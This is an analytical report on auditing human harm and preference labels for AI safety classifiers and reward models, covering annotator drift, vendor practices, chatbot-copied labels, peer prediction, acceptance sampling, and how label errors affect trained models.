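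Such collapses were rare, affecting 0.7% of workers, but sorting 200 photos is short and easy work compared with reading medical answers all day. Harm labels also provide much less data: if 5% of items are anchors, a session of 200 has only ten, too few to plot one person's accuracy over the session. The developer can instead combine sessions. A hundred of them contain 1,000 anchors, or about 250 for each quarter of a session, enough to show whether accuracy generally falls towards the end. Mou and colleagues warn that records of individual correctness could also be used to monitor workers, and recommend restricting the use of these records.

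### Drift, missing opinions and hard items

The previous section cited Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whether this figure measures the damage that unreliable annotators do depends on whom the researchers removed.

The figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied across prompts. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings and called the result inconsistency. They then split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took each panel's majority verdict.

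The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they all came from the less consistent half, compared with panels drawn from everyone. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The headline figure is probably the sum of the two counts.

The filter also did not use repeated items. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 95 has highly varied ratings within one theme, but may just be distinguishing between the two. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. The difference could also arise because people who consider almost everything in a sensitive theme harmful give similarly high ratings throughout. The measure does not account for time, so it cannot show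 drift.

In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person rated the same answer from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. They judged the causes by reading the content, and they selected only repeats with large differences, so the counts do not show how common each cause is.

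The pattern of label changes is better evidence of drifting standards. When an annotator's standards drift, their labels change mainly in one direction, and the shift grows with time. Annotators without an opinion change their labels in both directions even after a short gap, and many will choose "unsure" if the form offers it. When an item is hard, many annotators label it inconsistently while labeling other items consistently.

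Wording can make an item hard in this sense. PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and the two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Retraining annotators will not solve this unless the guidelines also specify how to judge such requests.

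### Distress as a possible cause

Distress could shift the ratings of a whole pool of annotators in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over those that direct the user to practical help. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and there is no direct evidence that strain alters preference ratings.

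If the effect exists, buying more labels will not remove it. Suppose a share *f* of labels comes from strained annotators, and strain adds δ to the chance that they prefer the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by *f*δ, regardless of the number of labels. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the preference for the comforting answer over an evenly matched one rises from 50% to 53%.

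Shared working conditions also reduce how much information a large pool of annotators provides. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their estimates are only as precise as those from 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and the true ones are unknown.

The proposed audit tests trained models with 200 prompts in four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures features such as how early the model offers comfort and how often it suggests other help. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be strong on distressing prompts and weak on neutral ones. But a company may have trained its model to respond this way on purpose, so the audit cannot identify strained annotators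 as the cause.

A developer with annotator codes and timestamps can test the idea more directly by checking whether each person's preference for comforting answers rises with the share of distressing items in their recent work. If no such trend remains after allowing for topic, model version and guideline changes, the hypothesis loses support. Assigning distressing items at random would give stronger evidence, but deliberately exposing people to more of them needs ethical review.

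### When disagreement is a real difference of view

A common objection to these checks is that disagreement between annotators carries information. A nurse who has worked with kidney patients may mark answers as harmful that everyone else passes, and she may be right. If she is, and the developer removes her labels as outliers, the dataset becomes more uniform but less safe. Abdulmumin and colleagues likewise want to keep disagreements caused by ambiguous tweets and reduce only those caused by how annotators worked.

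Hidden repeats are the most useful check here. The nurse should label the same answers the same way next month, whether they appear at the start or end of a session, and should object to other answers with the same fault. A tired annotator will contradict their earlier labels and will become less accurate on clear-cut anchors as the session goes on.

Two annotators may disagree about how strict to be or about what counts as a fault, and it also helps to check which. If they differ only in strictness, the stricter one should reject everything the more lenient one rejects. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, one annotator objected to 91 uses and the other to 66, but only 19 were the same. The two matched their own earlier labels 76% and 84% of the time, and each other's 74% of the time. Those rates are close, so the small overlap in objections is better evidence that the annotators were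 reacting to different things.

Annotators can be consistent and still misunderstand the task. Someone who takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" can apply that reading for months and pass every hidden repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria. The invented developer could easily start by asking each person to explain a few borderline labels. If someone has misread the guidelines, the developer should revise them. If the person instead holds a considered view, the developer should keep their labels separate and decide openly which standard its safety classifier will follow, because using a majority vote would settle that question without anyone noticing.

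## Auditing labels bought from a vendor

Many of the checks described so far need annotator codes, timestamps and a way to ask people why they chose a label. A developer that buys labels may have none of these, because it receives a file each month and another company manages the annotators.

### How purchased labelling works

The client, the company buying the labels, writes guidelines and sends items to the vendor. The vendor recruits contractors to label them and usually pays other contractors to review the results. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of answers.

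Software may do part of the reviewing. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), a large vendor's account of its own methods, describes AI agents that check each annotation against the project's rules, while human experts handle edge cases. Before using the agents, Scale requires them to match expert reviewers.

Contractors often do not know whom they are working for. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a writer, Katya, who took work from the vendor Mercor. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her what the project was for. An annotator in that position may not know that a "safe" label will decide which medical answers reach patients, and cannot ask the client about an unclear rule.

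### Why quality can fall after a good pilot

A pilot is poor evidence about the quality of labels delivered months later. The vendor knows that the contract depends on the pilot, and the pilot is small enough that the vendor can assign its best annotators and review every label. Once the contract is signed, the vendor can increase its profit by spending less on each label, as long as the client doesn't notice a difference. Quality can also rise over time. In the contract Lambert describes, the buyer expected the early batches to be the worst.

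Paying per task rewards speed. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They expected a summary to take four minutes, or $15 an hour. Someone who pasted the abstract into a chatbot and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

Hourly pay does not remove the pressure to rush if the vendor also sets a time for each task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Communications Workers of America, 2025) reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union that campaigns for these workers helped run the survey, so dissatisfied workers may be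 overrepresented.

Workers may also have to train at their own expense, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli complains in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. If nobody pays annotators to read new guidelines, frequent revisions by a careful client give them a reason to skim. In Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google raters at the contractor GlobalLogic described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines.

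Projects can also start and stop suddenly. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes later. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which involved thousands of contractors, and offered them a new one at $16 an hour instead of $21. According to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, one contractor who moved said the tasks were nearly identical. Mercor's head of communications called the claims "inaccurate", and its chief executive said the company had always described Musen as temporary. Nobody reported what happened to the quality of the labels. But experienced people may well leave after a 24% pay cut, and the client would still receive files in the same format.

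### Reports of spam and chatbot use

In 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* published a report based on internal documents about Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024, on a project that was supposed to employ subject experts. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents described contractors submitting gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT. A former manager told *Inc.* that nobody verified degrees, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some people Scale had removed returned by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to recognise AI-written text.

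A Scale spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be largely true, since contractors may have submitted a lot of spam that reviewers then removed. Settling this would require an audit of the labels Google received, and the coverage describes none. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), *Inc.* itself only asks whether Google's data suffered.

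A more recent report from September 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the contractors said others had lost their work for using AI. One admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter.

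The documents call AI detectors "not reliable" and forbid reviewers to use them. Reviewers look for a pattern of signs, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. The documents also forbid them to tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

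Neither report measures an effect on a released model, or even the share of delivered labels that were bad. One of the contractors said reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, but this is an impression and leaves out anyone they didn't catch. Another person told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers, which is sabotage and needs the security checks mentioned earlier.

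### How many annotators use chatbots

The first estimates of workers' chatbot use are from mid-2023. Veselovsky and colleagues bought summaries of medical abstracts from workers for $1 each and trained a classifier to recognise those written by ChatGPT. They estimated that workers had used a chatbot to produce 33–46% of the summaries, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. The sample was only 46 summaries by 44 people.

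A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, set a similar task on another platform, Prolific. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a chatbot. In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% without countermeasures and 16% when the researchers told workers directly not to use AI and made copying harder, either by showing the text as an image or by disabling copy and paste.

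The chatbot summaries scored higher on the researchers' measure of quality, keeping 40% of the essential keywords compared with 31% for human summaries, but they were also much more alike. A buyer who checks whether each item looks good may therefore see an improvement when workers start using chatbots.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have improved greatly and people no longer need to copy and paste to use them. For the more recent *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed chatbot use, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience of such work. Most relied on writing style or unusually fast completion to spot it, and only five of the 44 used automatic detectors.

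The survey measures how many researchers noticed the problem, not what share of workers use chatbots. Researchers who had encountered the problem were probably more likely to respond. For the share of workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using chatbots to answer open-ended questions. Nine respondents to their own survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

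None of these figures applies directly to harm labels. Marking an answer "safe" takes one click, so a chatbot saves time only if the annotator would otherwise have read the answer carefully. A label copied from a chatbot is also harder to spot than copied text, because a one-word label has no writing style.

### How copied labels raise agreement

Suppose three annotators judge each answer separately, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of answers, and the majority label is wrong about 3% of the time. Now suppose all three copy labels from the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time. The buyer sees agreement rise to almost 100%, but the share of wrong majority labels rises to 10%. Kappa would rise too, because it does not correct for annotators sharing a source.

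Even if a chatbot labels better than the average contractor, a buyer has two reasons to object to annotators using one. The buyer could run the chatbot directly and probably pay less, as Veselovsky and colleagues noted in 2023. More seriously, safety labels are supposed to provide an outside check on a model. If the invented health assistant and the annotators' chatbot both overlook the risks of a drug for people with kidney disease, the labels will mark the assistant's mistakes as correct.

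### Detecting copied labels with peer prediction

Peer prediction methods score people by how well their answers relate to other people's, without using correct answers. Simple versions fail when annotators copy from the same chatbot, because their matching labels earn high scores. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS) adapts one of these methods to look for agreement that copying from a chatbot cannot explain.

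The buyer first has a chatbot label the same items, then groups them by the chatbot's labels. For the health assistant, one group would contain the answers the chatbot marked safe, and the other those it marked harmful. The buyer carries out all later steps within each group, which is what conditioning on the chatbot's label means.

The next step is to find out which labels go together. For each pair of labels *a* and *b* in group *k*, the method calculates

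Δ(*a*, *b* | *k*) = *P*(*a*, *b* | *k*) − *P*(*a* | *k*) × *P*(*b* | *k*)

Here *P*(*a*, *b* | *k*) is how often two annotators give *a* and *b* to the same item, and the product is how often they would do so by chance. If Δ is positive, the pair counts as a match. When the only labels are "safe" and "harmful", a match normally means identical labels.

To score an annotator, the method compares each of their labels with a randomly chosen colleague's label for the same item and adds a point if they match. It then compares the annotator's label with the colleague's label for a different item in the same group and subtracts a point if those match. The final score is the average over the annotator's items, with each group weighted by its share of the batch.

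Suppose that careful annotators mark as harmful 10% of the answers the chatbot called safe, and that any two of them both mark 8% as harmful. Their labels match on 96% of shared answers and 82% of unrelated ones, so a careful annotator scores the difference, 0.14. Someone who copies the chatbot marks all of these answers safe. The copier's labels match a careful colleague's 90% of the time on both shared and unrelated answers, so the score is zero. Two copiers match each other 100% of the time in both cases and also score zero, although raw agreement would rank them above the careful annotators.

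The method can guarantee that annotators gain nothing from any kind of cheating only if the buyer's chatbot labels account for almost all of what the annotators' chatbot labels have in common with each other and with the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five models and found that it generally failed, even when the buyer and the annotators used the same model.

A weaker assumption is enough for simpler cheating, in which an annotator labels some items honestly and copies a chatbot's labels or guesses for the rest. The assumption is that, within each group, careful annotators' labels are more closely related to each other than chatbot labels are to each other or to careful annotators' labels. This generally held when the buyer used the same model as the annotators who copied. A buyer that does not know which model they use can calculate the score with several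 models and take the lowest result.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4's answers, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Raw agreement | Peer prediction without chatbot labels | With chatbot labels |
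|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the comment tasks, which are closest to harm labelling, conditioning on the chatbot added only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the improvement over raw agreement came from subtracting matches on unrelated items, which the older method already does. Conditioning helped far more with preference comparisons, the kind of label used to train reward models.

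Some original annotators scored below the average cheater, so a low score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating. Zhang and colleagues also had to assume that the original annotators were honest. Their tests used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's models may resemble careful annotators closely enough to violate even the weaker assumption. If a model judges better than people do, mistakes that people share can raise their scores.

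To use the method, the hypothetical developer would have to buy second labels. Buying them for 1,000 of the 10,000 answers would add 10% to the bill. Each of the 40 annotators would then have about 50 double-labelled answers, and a score based on 50 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.06. With that error, a score of 0.14 is barely distinguishable from zero, so the developer should combine several months of data before acting on any annotator's score.

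### How many labels to check

Peer prediction compares annotators with one another and cannot detect a mistake that all of them make. To find out how many labels in a batch are wrong, the developer needs its own experts to check a random sample. This is acceptance sampling, a standard method in manufacturing. The buyer decides in advance how many items to check, *n*, and how many errors to allow, *c*. If a share *p* of the batch is wrong, the chance of accepting it is

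*P*(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose that 8% of a month's 10,000 labels are wrong, or 800 labels. If the developer checks 200 and allows up to 10 errors, it will accept the batch about 7% of the time. If it checks 50 and allows up to 2, it will accept about 23% of the time. The smaller check is also harder on good batches:

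| True error rate | Accepted: 200 checked, up to 10 errors | Accepted: 50 checked, up to 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 81% |
| 5% | 58% | 54% |
| 8% | 7% | 23% |
| 12% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

At two minutes a label, a clinician needs nearly seven hours to check 200 labels and less than two to check 50. Batch size hardly affects the protection a sample gives, so checking 200 labels from a batch of 100,000 would give almost the same protection.

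A developer who repeats even the small check every month will find a lasting problem quickly, since the chance that three successive batches with 8% errors all pass is about 1%. Both checks give much less protection if the vendor may resubmit a rejected batch unchanged. With three attempts, a batch with 8% errors passes the small check 54% of the time and the large one 19%. Correcting only the errors found in the sample achieves little, since a sample of 200 would contain about 16 of the 800 wrong labels.

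Mistakes by the experts also affect the result. If they wrongly reject 3% of correct labels, a batch with a true error rate of 3% will appear to have a rate of nearly 6% and will probably fail the larger check. A second expert should therefore review each apparent error without seeing the first expert's verdict.

A high acceptance rate means little unless the buyer knows how strict the checks were. Scale AI reports that the labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. A batch with an error rate of about 1.4% would pass the smaller check about 97% of the time, and a batch with twice that error rate would pass the larger check about as often.

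### Which labels to check

A simple random sample measures the overall error rate, which can be acceptable even when the most important labels are bad. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are really harmful, and annotators mark 400 of them safe but make no other mistakes. They have missed one harmful answer in five, but the overall error rate is only 4%, and the batch passes the larger check 82% of the time.

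The developer can prevent this by sampling each type of harm separately. If 1,000 of the answers concern doses and 200 of those have wrong labels, a sample of 100 dose answers will contain about 20 errors. To find missed harms, the sample must include answers that annotators marked safe. To calculate an overall error rate, the developer has to weight each group's rate by the group's share of the batch. Otherwise, the extra dose answers will make the batch look worse than it is.

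Sampling by annotator shows whether errors are concentrated in a few people's work. Suppose 40 annotators supply 250 labels each. Four of them get 44% wrong and the other 36 get 4% wrong, which again makes 8% overall. The developer checks five labels from each person, then checks more from anyone with at least two errors. On average, the first round will flag about three of the four careless annotators. It will also flag one careful annotator every two months. Retraining or replacing four people costs much less than rejecting 10,000 labels.

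### Second opinions and second vendors

In blind double-labelling, a second annotator labels the same item without seeing the first label. A vendor's reviewers often see the label they are reviewing, and approving it is the quickest way to finish.

Double-labelling can also save expert time. If two annotators are each wrong on 8% of answers and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 147 of 1,000 answers and both be wrong on about six. A clinician who reads only the 147 disagreements will find nearly all the wrongly labelled answers. But if the annotators have become lenient together, or are using the same chatbot, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the clinician will miss far more than six. The clinician should therefore also read a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

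If a vendor labels fewer answers "harmful", it is difficult to tell from its labels alone whether the assistant has become safer or the annotators more lenient. A second vendor can help. Suppose the developer sends 500 of each month's answers to both vendors. If the main vendor's share of "harmful" labels falls from 20% to 16% over several months and the other vendor's stays at 20%, the answers probably have not become safer. The extra labels would add about 5% to the bill if the vendors charge the same.

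However, the two vendors may share workers. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter featured in Longreads, worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. If vendors recruit the same people, or their annotators use the same chatbots, their labels may drift in the same direction. The developer can ask both vendors where they recruit, but it will still need its anchor set, whose labels come from neither vendor.

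### Contract terms

A buyer can get most of these checks only if the contract provides for them. The contract should require a provenance record with every label. The buyer should be the one to choose the audit sample, and should do so after delivery, so that the vendor cannot give those items special attention. If a batch fails, the vendor should have different people relabel the affected part, or the whole batch if the errors are widespread.

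The vendor should also give notice before it changes annotators' pay, its review software or its subcontractors, or replaces a large share of the annotators. The buyer can then have the old and new groups label some of the same items. Mercor told Fowler that it gives workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change. Clients could ask for a specific number of days' notice.

A ban on chatbots, like the one in Mercor's contracts, is reasonable for harm labels because the buyer is paying for human judgement. But a ban is hard to enforce, and so is a duty to disclose chatbot use. In the Prolific study, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted to it. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that penalising workers on unreliable signals is an ethical problem. A fair contract would require several kinds of evidence before a worker loses pay, and would give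 the worker a chance to respond.

Some contract terms should protect the annotators' ability to work carefully. The buyer can require paid time for reading new guidelines, base time allowances on a trial with its own staff, and require that confidentiality agreements let annotators send questions about the guidelines directly to the client. These terms raise the price, and a small buyer may not be able to get them, but it can still check 200 labels a month without the vendor's permission.

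## Measuring what worse labels do to reward models and safety classifiers

A developer can learn from an audit that 8% of its labels are wrong, but not how much those errors will change its models. That depends largely on whether the errors are random or directional. Random errors fall equally in all directions, while directional errors mostly go one way, as when annotators increasingly mark harmful answers safe. Many random errors often have little effect on a model, but far fewer directional errors can change its behavior.

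### How random errors flatten a reward model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, it turns comparisons into scores. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

The gap between the scores therefore equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If annotators prefer A 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, or 2.20.

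Now suppose that annotators flip a random share *e* of their choices. The labels will favour A if annotators preferred A and did not flip the choice, or preferred B and did. The share of labels favouring A is then

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

The table applies this to a weak, a strong and a very strong preference, with the score gap in brackets.

| Labels flipped | True preference 60% | True preference 90% | True preference 99% |
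|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.99 (4.60) |
| 10% | 0.58 (0.32) | 0.82 (1.52) | 0.89 (2.11) |
| 20% | 0.56 (0.24) | 0.74 (1.05) | 0.79 (1.35) |

As long as annotators flip fewer than half of the labels, the better answer still wins most comparisons, so a reward model can learn to rank answers correctly, but it needs more data. Im and Li calculate in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) that when the two sides are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the share of labels flipped. Compared with no flips, that factor is about 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%.

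Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for the strongest preferences. When 10% of labels are flipped, no gap can exceed 2.20, however bad the worse answer is. With clean labels, the gap for a 99% preference is 11 times the gap for a 60% preference, but with 10% flips it is only 6.5 times. The reward model then penalizes an answer that recommends a fatal dose too little compared with one that is only badly worded.

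This calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that people make as many mistakes on clear comparisons as on close ones. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time in the one-fifth of comparisons with the largest score gaps, but less than half the time in the one-fifth with the smallest. Real errors therefore probably affect close calls more, and severe harms less, than the formula implies.

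An error on one pair can also spread to pairs that nobody compared, because odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. The predicted odds of A beating B are then about 2 to 1. If label errors lower the 99% to 98%, those odds become even. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) reports that small deviations matter most when preferences are near 0% or 100%.

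### What a flatter reward does during training

When developers train an assistant, or policy, against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty from its score for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the policy initially gives answers A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of A by exp(gap), where the gap is A's reward score minus B's. If A is the better answer and people prefer it 90% of the time, the trained policy gives A 90% of the time with clean labels, 82% with 10% of labels flipped, and 74% with 20% flipped. A smaller penalty would raise all three figures but would also give the policy more freedom to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

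Training also slows when a reward model's scores are closer together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows as reward variance falls, in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Reward variance measures how widely scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to give. The result holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. When flipping 20% of labels shrinks a score gap from 2.20 to 1.05, the variance falls by 77% and the minimum training time rises by a factor of about 1.6.

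Developers often rescale rewards before training, which reverses the effect of worse labels if they have shrunk all reward differences by the same factor. Rescaling does not restore the relative penalties for severe and mild faults, or correct mistakes in the ranking. Policy training can amplify those mistakes because the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Testing the reward model alone may therefore underestimate the damage.

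### How directional errors move a classifier

Suppose the invented developer trains its safety classifier on 10,000 answers. Of these, 2,000 are harmful, including 300 borderline cases such as doses without the kidney warning. In January the annotators mark all 300 as harmful, but by September they mark 60% of such cases as safe. Then 180 labels are wrong, or 1.8% of the total. But if the classifier cannot tell these cases apart and predicts their more common label, it will pass all 300. If the annotators had marked only 40% as safe, it would still have blocked them all.

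More labels from the same annotators would only strengthen the evidence that such answers are usually safe. The table shows what clinicians might find if they checked the classifier's decisions. It also shows the result of a drift towards strictness.

| | January | After growing leniency | After growing strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harms, out of 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 400 (20%) | 50 (2.5%) |
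| Safe answers blocked, out of 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 100 (1.3%) | 450 (5.6%) |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 95% | 95% |

Lenient labeling quadruples the number of missed harms, and strict labeling more than doubles the number of safe answers refused. Accuracy falls by two points in both cases, so it does not show which has happened.

Directional errors can also mislead a developer who sets the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks an answer. Suppose the developer chooses the threshold that blocks 1% of answers labelled safe. With 180 harmful answers mislabelled as safe, 8,180 answers have that label, so the classifier can block at most 81 of them. Even a classifier that scored every harmful answer above every safe one would let through at least 99 of the 180.

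Average scores are a poor guide to performance at such strict thresholds. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared LeanGuard, a small classifier, with one that writes out its reasoning first. Their average F1 scores, which reflect both missed harms and false alarms, were within about a point of each other. But when Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%.

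Label errors that roughly balance out across a dataset can still lean in one direction within a group of examples. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators rechecked prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. They moved 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which often disguise a harmful request, the shift from safe to harmful was 18.7%, compared with 7.0% among ordinary prompts. A classifier trained on the original labels could learn to treat disguised harmful requests as safe.

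Label errors can also teach a classifier to block too much. *Protect* (2025) used a language model to relabel the training data for a set of safety classifiers, which changed about 21% of the labels. Most of the corrections were to items wrongly marked as violations, though this count depends on the model's own judgement of what a violation is.

### When the test labels are wrong

Worse test labels can make an unchanged classifier look worse. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of answers and the test labels contain a share *e* of random errors, its measured accuracy is

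*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If random label error rises from 5% to 10%, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 95% of the time falls from 90.5% to 86%. A developer might see that 4.5-point drop and retrain a model that had not changed. A developer who knows the label error rate *e* can recover the true accuracy *a* from the measured accuracy *m* with *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

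The distortion is much greater for rare harms. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. Of 10,000 test answers, 2,600 would be labeled harmful, but 800 of those are safe. A perfect classifier would mark those 800 as safe, so it would appear to miss 31% of harms. If only 2% of answers were harmful, it would appear to miss 84%.

These formulas do not apply when the classifier has learned the annotators' leniency, because the classifier and the annotators then make the same mistakes. In September the vendor's labels mark 60% of borderline harms safe, so a lenient classifier that passes them all scores 60% on these cases. January's classifier correctly blocks them all but scores 40%, so a developer comparing the two classifiers on fresh vendor labels would choose the worse one.

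Developers may also blame the test labels too readily. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI reviewed its own safety classifier's failures and concluded that most of the apparent missed harms were benchmark errors. That is plausible, given how strongly label errors distort this measure. But reviewing failures alone can only raise the score, because it never finds harms that both the classifier and the label missed.

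### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by corrupting a known share of the training labels and testing the trained model on uncorrupted ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with reward models. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Na corrupted the training labels of safety classifiers.

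| Source | Model and training data | Errors added | Measure | No added errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 25% / 50% of labels replaced at random | Pairs ranked correctly | 84.3% | 80.4% / 75.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 10% / 40% flipped, depending on the item | Pairs ranked correctly | 68.2% | 61.8% / 51.9% |
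| *Learning Where It Matters* | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic HH | 10% / 40% flipped at random | Pairs ranked correctly | 63.3% | 62.3% / 57.0% |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic HH | 10% / 40% flipped, depending on length | Pairs ranked correctly | 63.3% | 51.7% / 52.0% |
| Na | LeanGuard, 395 million parameters | 10% / 30% flipped at random | F1 | 83.0 | 82.2 / 80.6 |
| Na | T5, 220 million parameters | 10% / 30% flipped at random | F1 | 80.0 | 78.7 / 75.4 |

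The two Pythia-2.8B rows give the clearest evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by one percentage point, while flipping 10% according to length lowered it by 11.6 points and left the model close to guessing. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because accuracy does not fall steadily as more labels are flipped by length and is 54.3% at both 20% and 30%. Two methods designed to resist label errors kept accuracy above 62% when 10% of labels were flipped by length, but at 40% one fell to 52.0% and the other to 44.9%.

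The error rates in the reward-model experiment overstate how many preferences were reversed. HelpSteer2 has seven grades of preference, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, so a random replacement reverses a preference only about three times in seven. Replacing 50% of labels therefore reverses about 21%. At that level, accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, but it fell to 74.3% when the researchers replaced 75% of the labels.

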